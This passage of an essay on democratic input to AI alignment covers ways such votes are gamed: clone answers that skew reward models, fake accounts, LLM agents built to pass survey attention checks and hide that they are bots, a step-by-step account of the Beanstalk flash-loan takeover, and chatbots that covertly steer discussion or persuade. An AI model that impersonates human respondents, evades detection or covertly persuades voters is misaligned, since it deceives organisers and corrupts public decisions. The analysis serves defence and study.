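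For a learned voting rule, developers can at least estimate the most that a participant could gain by misreporting, which An and Du call regret. The first annotator's regret without payments is $25. Training can penalise regret, but estimating it requires software to search for the most profitable lie, and a weak search may miss it. Some learned auction rules seemed strategyproof during training but failed when tested with a more thorough search.

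### Adding copies of an answer

An attacker can also add options to the ballot. When 55 people ranked three answers A-B-C and 45 ranked them B-C-A, B won the Borda count only because C was on the ballot. A supporter of B could add C, a slightly worse copy of B, to get this result. With nine such copies, each worse than the last, B could win even if 90 of 100 voters preferred A. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner would still choose A, which beats B and every copy head to head.

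Reward models share this weakness because their scores follow average win rates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) demonstrated this with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. An ordinary reward model gave romance the highest average score, but art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions to the data.

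They correct for this by weighting each answer by the share of possible answers closest to it. With this correction, adding the copies hardly changed the scores for the three topics. In another example, three answers sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. After a copy is added nearby, the original has a weight of 0.025 and the copy 0.395, for a total of 0.42. The copy therefore adds a little influence to its side, but far less than it would if every answer had equal weight.

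The correction depends on how closeness is measured, so an attacker could look for paraphrases that people consider equivalent but the measure places far apart. Procaccia and colleagues also caution that their test doesn't show how common the problem is in real training data.

### One person with many accounts

Quadratic voting is particularly vulnerable to fake accounts when votes depend on the square root of what an account holds. Splitting a holding evenly across m accounts multiplies its votes by √m, whereas splitting gains nothing under one vote per token.

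*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that weighting votes by the square root of holdings reduces the relative power of the largest holders and increases that of the smallest. This effect disappears if the largest holders can pose as many small ones.

If every account instead receives the same number of free credits, as on Inclusive.AI, each fake account adds another budget. A hundred accounts then have 100 times the influence of one, as they would in an ordinary vote.

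Fake accounts used to need people or crude scripts to run them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent built with OpenAI's o4-mini model. It has an invented age, income and political party, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and bots. The respondent also declined 97.7% of the time when given tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language.

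A small number of fake responses can change a close result. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. If a consultation of 1,000 people split 510 to 490, adding 21 fake votes to the losing side would reverse the result.

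The attack also needs few resources. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small, freely available models on one computer. The models passed the main attention checks in every completed run, and 600 attempts at the survey took about three hours. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that commercial agents were less consistent. Some refused to fill in surveys on ethical grounds. On one survey, Perplexity's agent finished 7 of 30 attempts, but in all 7 it selected an option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid using AI.

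### How common fake respondents are

There is much less evidence of such attacks in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of around 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Fewer than 1% of the responses contained text that a person probably hadn't written. On a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses, but those answers were poor enough to suggest older bots rather than modern chatbots. This is still a problem for preference training, since much of the published research has relied on Mechanical Turk.

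Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants, funded the study and built its detection tool. The tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't test the tool. Finding few AI responses also doesn't rule out agents designed to evade detection.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) mainly objects that passing one survey's checks is much easier than surviving for months on a platform that tracks each participant's identity, device and past answers. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is important. Westwood's experiment shows that software can fill in a survey convincingly, but not that an attacker could get hundreds of accounts into a well-run panel. However, a vote on the behaviour of a widely used AI model would offer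 attackers a much bigger reward than the few dollars they can earn from a survey.

### What identity checks achieve

The best protection may be to choose the voters instead of letting them sign up. Westwood considers panels with open enrolment the most exposed, and thinks surveys that contact random addresses or telephone numbers are probably immune.

Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 fake people to a register of 250 million adults. If only 2% of real people accept an invitation, organisers need to invite about 50,000 people at random to get 1,000 participants. Even if every fake person invited accepts, only two would get in on average. In an open vote with 1,000 real participants, the same 10,000 fakes would outnumber them ten to one.

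No such register exists for the whole world, which is a problem for consultations as international as OpenAI's. Organisers can check identity documents instead, but that excludes people who don't have any. It also gives someone a record linking people's names to their political opinions, unless the system carefully separates the check from the ballot. Westwood, in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), argues that the technology to verify human participation exists and only the will to use it is missing. That seems too simple given the problems of exclusion and privacy.

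Verifying that a voter is a real person also doesn't prove that the person wrote the answers. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may not have been using AI. This matters most for exercises that ask people to write principles or explain their choices. If many participants paste in suggestions from the same chatbot, organisers may mistake its wording for public agreement.

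### Votes that a few people control

An attacker doesn't need fake voters if a few real accounts hold most of the voting power. The ten largest delegates control nearly all the delegated votes in a typical DAO, and few other members take part. Madhwal and colleagues found that turnout in recent votes averaged only 4.3% of all tokens in the median DAO. Someone who bought 5% of the tokens in such a DAO could outvote everyone who normally participates. In at least half of the DAOs with suitable data, one or two delegates held a majority of the delegated votes.

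*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that the Gini coefficient for voting power is above 0.94 in large DAOs and is 0.99 at Compound. A coefficient of 1 would mean that one account held all the voting power.

Requiring a higher turnout is one defence, but it can stop an organisation from deciding anything. In 11 of the 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the required turnout already exceeded the total number of delegated votes.

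*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, points out that a takeover is especially tempting when the organisation's money is worth more than its voting tokens. If a DAO holds $100 million and all its tokens are worth $60 million, a majority costs about $31 million at the current price. Buying that many tokens would raise the price, but the attacker could still make a large profit.

### How borrowed votes emptied Beanstalk

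On 17 April 2022, an attacker took over a DAO without buying a lasting stake. Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay close to one dollar, and its members voted with tokens. An emergency procedure let a proposal take effect after only 24 hours if it had about two thirds of the voting power behind it. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker waited until the 24-hour period had passed.
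2. They took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. The borrower of a flash loan must repay it within the same blockchain transaction, or the whole transaction is cancelled.
3. They used the money to obtain tokens with about 80% of the voting power.
4. They voted for the proposal and carried it out, which sent Beanstalk's funds to their own account.
5. They repaid the loan and kept the rest.

After the wait, the rest of the attack happened in a single transaction, so nobody could vote against the proposal once the attacker had the tokens. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million. Other sources put the total damage at $182 million, probably because they include Beanstalk's own currency. The developers shut down voting and paused the system only after the money was gone.

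The Paypers reports that Beanstalk's project leads blamed the way the system counted votes, because it gave newly acquired tokens full voting power at once. One remedy is to count only tokens that members held before anyone submitted the proposal. Another is to weight tokens by how long people have held them. If votes depended on each member's average holding over the previous 30 days, someone who borrowed a billion tokens for a minute would have the voting power of about 23,000. Either rule stops a flash loan, but not someone who buys tokens and waits. Both also reduce the influence of new members.

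Votes on AI could become concentrated in a similar way if many people let AI representatives vote for them. If most of those representatives used one company's model, an update could change millions of votes at once. Limiting the share of votes cast through any one model would help, provided the company couldn't offer the same model under several names.

### Control over the discussion

Whoever runs a vote can influence the result without changing any ballots. An AI system that chairs the discussion or drafts the options has some of this power, even if nobody intends to use it.

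*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people who divided real donations among charities through five-minute discussions in groups of three. AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, although measures of participation did not improve. They also trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitator influenced the outcome. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Still, asking participants whether a process felt fair is not a reliable way to detect steering.

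Whoever drafts a group's statements can influence the outcome as much as whoever chairs the discussion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews the system by Tessler and colleagues that writes statements for a group to agree on. The system's first drafts reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. After participants criticised the drafts, the revised versions gave minority views too much weight. Participants hadn't voted for this change, though some people might welcome it. Organisers could have several models from different companies write drafts, and let participants add their own.

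### Persuasion by the system on the ballot

An AI developer has a direct interest in votes about how its models should behave, and its models may be talking to the voters. These conversations can be very persuasive. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. People have less fixed opinions about most ballot measures. PsyPost reports that, in the same research, a chatbot raised sceptics' support for one measure by nearly 15 points.

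Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). The most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). Human campaigners may struggle to compete, since AI outperformed human experts, including four world champion debaters, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

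All these experiments made people discuss a chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some participants, it secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

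| Shift towards the chatbot's position | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift in the hypothetical vote was too small to distinguish from chance. Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because opportunities for it rarely arose. Even after the researchers began suggesting economic topics to everyone, 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

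This is reassuring about ordinary chatbot use, but much less so about formal consultations. A platform that asks participants to discuss the ballot question with a chatbot, as Inclusive.AI did, creates the kind of conversation that changes minds. Delaying the vote would help only partly. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, about 60% of a chatbot's effect on opinions about social media remained after three weeks.

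Warnings can help too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they were told it was trying to. But people can only be warned if the company admits what its chatbot is doing or outsiders find out.

Organisers could also test for persuasion directly by giving a random half of the voters written arguments from both sides instead of a chatbot. With 500 people in each half, a 21-percentage-point difference in how the two halves voted would be obvious. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 39,000 people in each half, so a small bias could still decide a close vote unnoticed.

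## Whether a vote gives the right to decide

Even a vote free of fraud and manipulation may not give the winners a right to decide how an AI system treats everyone else. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual arguments for such a right: democratic decisions make the use of power legitimate, treat people as moral equals, keep a few from dominating the rest, and draw on more people's knowledge.

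The argument from equality is the easiest of these to apply to AI. When people disagree about the police question, a company's staff have no special insight into which answer is right, and an equal vote avoids treating anyone's judgment as worth less. Spreading power also makes it harder for a few executives to bias a widely used chatbot towards their own politics. The argument from knowledge works best where people know things that developers don't, such as which details a blind user needs in a picture description.

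The argument from consent is weaker than it sounds, because the losing side voted against the rule, people who did not vote agreed to nothing, and many users may never have heard of the vote. At most, voters consent to the procedure, and even that consent means little if they could not refuse.

Not every decision needs a vote. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for one is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify holding a vote. These conditions hold for the safety threshold that a powerful model must meet before its release, but not for how formal a chatbot should be with one user, so the user can make that choice.

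### Deep democracy

Tyler John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025) makes a more ambitious case, for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to a process that responds to every person's values, including how strongly they hold them. The proposal is unrelated to deep voting. John presents it as the next-best option for someone who wants the distant future to go well and might otherwise try to build AGI that pursues their own values. More powerful people may build it first, imposing one's values on everyone is coercive, and a race between many people trying to do so could destroy much of what they all care about.

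Part of the appeal of dividing control among moral views is that it hedges against moral error. Suppose ten moral views each have a tenth of the population behind them, only one is right, and nobody can tell which. If a view chosen at random takes control of everything, there is a 10% chance of an excellent future and a 90% chance of losing nearly everything of value. If each view instead controls a tenth of the world's resources, the right one is certain to get its tenth.

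Sharing removes risk without changing the average. It can also raise the average if people with different views trade. People who care mostly about animals and people who care mostly about art could each give up things that matter little to them, and both would get more of what they want than their original shares could provide. But the argument weakens if people use one view's share for things that are terrible by the standards of the right view.

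Readers who replied to the post wanted to know what the process would actually be. One pointed out that "responsive to everyone's values" is close to good by definition, and that any specific system involves trade-offs. A candidate in the discussion was Nash bargaining, which picks the option with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where uᵢ is person i's benefit from the option and dᵢ is their benefit from the fallback, meaning what happens if nobody agrees. Options that leave anyone worse off than the fallback don't count. This avoids comparing one person's units with another's, because doubling all of one person's numbers doubles every product and leaves the winner unchanged.

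However, the result depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose option A would give one group 2 units more than it has today and a second group 10 more, while option B would give them 4 and 6 more. If the fallback is today's situation, B wins by 24 (4 × 6) to 20 (2 × 10). If the fallback would cost the first group 10 units, that group's gain becomes 12 under A and 14 under B, and A wins by 120 (12 × 10) to 84 (14 × 6). The first group gets less because it has more to lose if the groups fail to agree, so whoever sets the fallback can determine which option wins.

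The reader who called the idea close to good by definition also doubted that AI companies will ever have to choose whose values to build in, since they mostly sell models that follow customers' instructions. In this reader's view, trade already gives people more of what they care about most, and distributing wealth more equally might achieve much of what deep democracy is meant to do. This is a fair point about today's chatbots, but trade does little for people who are affected by a system and have nothing to sell.

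The same reader argued that a company with total power should give it up, because an AI that ruled the world by a fair formula would still be a monopoly. John's argument seems strongest when the alternative is one person or company imposing its values, but it is less convincing as a reason to build a single system that decides everything.

### Bad preferences, hostile majorities and uninformed voters

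Deep democracy and ordinary voting both assume that preferences are the right thing to combine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences fail to capture much of what people value, and that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate.

For example, a patient may prefer to hear that a lump is harmless, but a medical chatbot that gives false reassurance has failed as an adviser. Training it on the answers patients like would make false reassurance more common. Patients could still vote on the standard the chatbot should follow, and someone who dreads bad news might well vote for a chatbot that reports it honestly. The objection is therefore more damaging to preference training, which counts reactions to single answers, than to votes on written principles.

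A majority can also choose something unjust. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) distinguishes the majority's choice from the public interest. Everyone has an interest in freedom from harassment, but most people may not recognise a form of harassment that only a marginalised group experiences. Quadratic voting helps such a group only when the majority doesn't feel strongly. In the earlier example, ten blind users beat 80 sighted opponents by 90 votes to 80 because each opponent spent a single credit. If each opponent had spent four credits on two votes, the opponents would have won by 160 to 90.

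Constitutions deal with this by protecting some rights from ordinary votes, and an AI system's written principles could do the same. Somebody would have to choose those rights, and a majority might choose badly too. But taking away the vote doesn't protect minorities either. For example, nobody had voted for the policy that stopped an app from describing people to its blind users.

Voters may also know too little. Few people could judge whether a training method will make a model more likely to deceive its users. Condorcet's argument that large groups make good decisions depends on the average voter being right more than half the time. When eleven independent voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

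One answer is to brief a random sample of citizens before they vote, as citizens' assemblies do. Another is to ask the public which risks are acceptable and ask experts which methods would keep a model within those limits. The two roles overlap, because experts who estimate a risk also decide which harms to count, but this approach gives voters questions they can reasonably answer.

### The power to object

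A vote settles a question at one moment, often before anyone knows how the result will work in practice. Cohen and Suzor argue that people also need ways to contest decisions afterwards. Courts and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against institutions, do this for government decisions. Cohen and Suzor describe three conditions for effective challenges to AI companies:

- People can organise, so that they share the cost and can recognise a common problem.
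- Power is divided, so that the company doesn't judge every complaint against itself.
- Outsiders can get information that the company doesn't control.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that people may reject a system that works well if they can't see who wrote its rules or get a credible review of a decision.

An appeal is clearly more useful than one vote among millions to someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a loan. But organised groups with money and lawyers are better at contesting decisions, as Cohen and Suzor recognise in discussing the economic barriers that public interest groups face. A ballot gives people with no organisation behind them the same weight as everyone else. It therefore makes more sense to use both, with votes for general rules and appeals for the mistakes those rules cause.

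### Six levels of democratic power

Companies can call very different arrangements "democratic". Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, ranks them by how much power has moved from a company or other authority to a democratic process. The table illustrates the levels with rules on how an AI system may persuade people.

| Level | Power of the public process | Rules on persuasion |
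|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes them |
| 1 | Advises | The public makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them |
| 2 | Writes a decision that applies by default | The public's rules take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must follow the public's rules if they are lawful and feasible |
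| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition is met | For example, each new model automatically triggers a decision |
| 5 | Also controls when and how the public decides | The public process can change its own procedures, within checks and balances |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise at level 1. The public's principles informed a research model, and Anthropic later used one clause to train a model it released, but the company was free to ignore the principles. If it had set criteria beforehand for accepting or rejecting them, the exercise could have reached level 2. A binding promise to adopt them would have made it level 3.

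Meta's Oversight Board is an expert panel that reviews the company's decisions about posts. Its rulings on individual posts are binding and regular, which puts them at level 4, but its opinions on broader policy are only advice, so they are at level 1.

Meta did not design the board to represent the public, though, so a high level doesn't guarantee a democratic process. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess process quality separately, including whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. They warn against giving a poor process more power, because it could lock in a bad decision. Authority can also be limited, for example by having a binding decision expire after two years.

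### Facebook's user votes

Facebook tried something much more ambitious than a consultation between 2009 and 2012. In February 2009, it changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they left. About 150,000 users joined a protest group, according to EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012). Facebook withdrew the change and promised users a say. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, describe how the system worked:

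1. Facebook published a proposed policy and invited comments, in principle for thirty days.
2. If the proposal attracted more than 7,000 comments, users had seven days to vote on it.
3. The result was binding if at least 30% of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

Only three of twelve proposals went to a vote, and the first of those skipped the comment stage.

| Vote | People who voted | Result | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
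|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 600,000 | 74.4% for the new policy | 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 86.9% against | About 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 88.1% against | About 318 million |

Facebook adopted its proposal all three times. Computerworld's *Votes are in* reported that it did so in 2009 even though turnout was about a hundredth of what the rule required. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) joked about the poor turnout and noted that just comparing the old and new documents took an hour.

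Before the second vote, the privacy activist Max Schrems set up a website that helped gather the 7,000 comments. Voters rejected the new policy, but Facebook treated the result as advice and went ahead, according to the announcement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. That November, the company proposed ending the votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, explained that the comment threshold had rewarded quantity over quality.

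The final vote was therefore partly about whether users should keep their right to vote. Turnout would have had to be about 475 times as high for the result to be binding. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), Schrage announced that the changes would go ahead, with some clarifications prompted by comments from users and talks with regulators.

Critics thought Facebook had made failure inevitable. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* complained that Facebook notified only the 2 million users who followed its governance page. Facebook disputed such complaints, telling Computerwoche that it had shown users nearly a billion notices about a vote (*User vote on Facebook privacy policies hasn't stemmed criticism*). Engelmann and colleagues found complaints that emails had gone to spam folders, and also note that voters had to accept or reject each document as a whole. The last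 document combined new message filters and the sharing of Instagram data with the end of voting.

The turnout rule addressed a real problem. Fewer than one user in a thousand took part in the last vote, and those who did were probably unusually worried about privacy. But counting non-voters as supporters of the company is a poor solution. A random sample of a thousand users would have given better evidence of what a billion people wanted, and would have been far easier than finding 318 million voters.

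On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, Facebook's rules looked like level 4, because enough comments automatically triggered a vote that could be binding. In practice, the votes had the power of level 1. Facebook waived its turnout rule in 2009, when users agreed with the company, but followed it in 2012, when they disagreed.

### Why companies ask without being bound

Harvard's Ash Center (2024) argues that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the inputs still decides where they are welcome. In its view, a company with tens of billions of dollars in investment will ultimately follow its investors' interests, whatever its formal structure. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews in which people working on AI described quick, narrow consultations that rarely covered whether to build a product or what problem it should solve. Critics see such exercises as public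 relations.

The companies have given reasons for keeping the final say. OpenAI set aside some participants' wishes because of risks it had not asked them to consider. Facebook justified its decision in 2012 partly by saying it was accountable in other ways. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Schrage cited its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, an Irish audit of its data practices and its new obligations as a publicly traded company. Those are serious checks, but regulators enforce the law, and a lawful policy can still be unpopular.

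Shareholders may also object to giving power away. Ovadya and colleagues reply that doing so voluntarily could harm a company less than new regulation or a loss of public trust. They don't think governments can do the job alone, because companies have more of the relevant information and can act faster, and some governments are undemocratic. They respond to the worry that votes would slow AI development by arguing that better methods can make democratic decisions faster.

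Level 2 seems a sensible next step for most companies. Before a vote, a company could publish its grounds for a veto, such as illegality or a serious risk to safety, and then explain which ground applies if it rejects the result. OpenAI could still have refused to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences, but it would have had to name that kind of risk in advance. Someone outside the company would also need the power to enforce the promise, or the company could abandon it as Facebook did.

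### Whether people accept rules that come from a vote

Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether people accept an AI system's rules more readily when the public has voted on them. The closest evidence about AI concerns who should make the rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between two imaginary regulatory proposals at a time. People were about three percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put governments rather than technology companies in charge. Putting safety ahead of innovation had four times as large an effect. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred company control, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

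The best evidence on voting itself comes from an Irish experiment that Germann, Marien and Muradova report in *Scaling Up?* (2022). They asked 1,309 people whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week, then described an invented decision that always went against the person's view. Parliament made the decision in some versions and a referendum did in others, sometimes after a citizens' assembly had given advice. The table shows how each feature changed people's ratings on scales from 0 to 10.

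| Feature of the process | Fairness | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly, advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Citizens' assembly, advice rejected | +0.45 | +0.14 |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The 0.14 increase is too small to distinguish from chance. An advisory assembly therefore made people on the losing side more willing to accept the decision only when decision-makers followed its advice. A referendum had a larger effect. Both effects were largest among people with little trust in politicians.

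This suggests that AI companies would gain little acceptance by consulting the public and then overruling the result. But Irish people are used to referendums run by the state, and may not feel the same about a vote run by a company about its own product.

People don't always prefer decisions made by ordinary citizens. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed decisions about posts to US Facebook users and varied who had supposedly made them. Users considered expert panels more legitimate than juries of fellow users or algorithms, but whether they agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had made it. Because the study tested decisions about individual posts, not the writing of rules, its findings may apply more to appeals than to votes.

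Some reported gains in trust are much larger. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance*, written by a former Meta employee, reports that Taiwanese citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, and attributes the rise to new digital tools and changes in how the government communicated. So much else changed in those six years that the tools' own effect is hard to judge.

How organisers present a result can also affect whether the losers accept it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 people on workplace policies such as the minimum wage. Some participants could explore a chart of other people's predicted support for each policy and listen to recordings of the experiences behind their views. All participants then saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the chart rated the decisions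 as more legitimate and trusted the process more, although they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

When a vote is fair, the chart is a useful way to help the losers understand the result. But it gave participants no extra power over the decision, so a company could use the same method to make an advisory vote feel more legitimate while keeping all the power.
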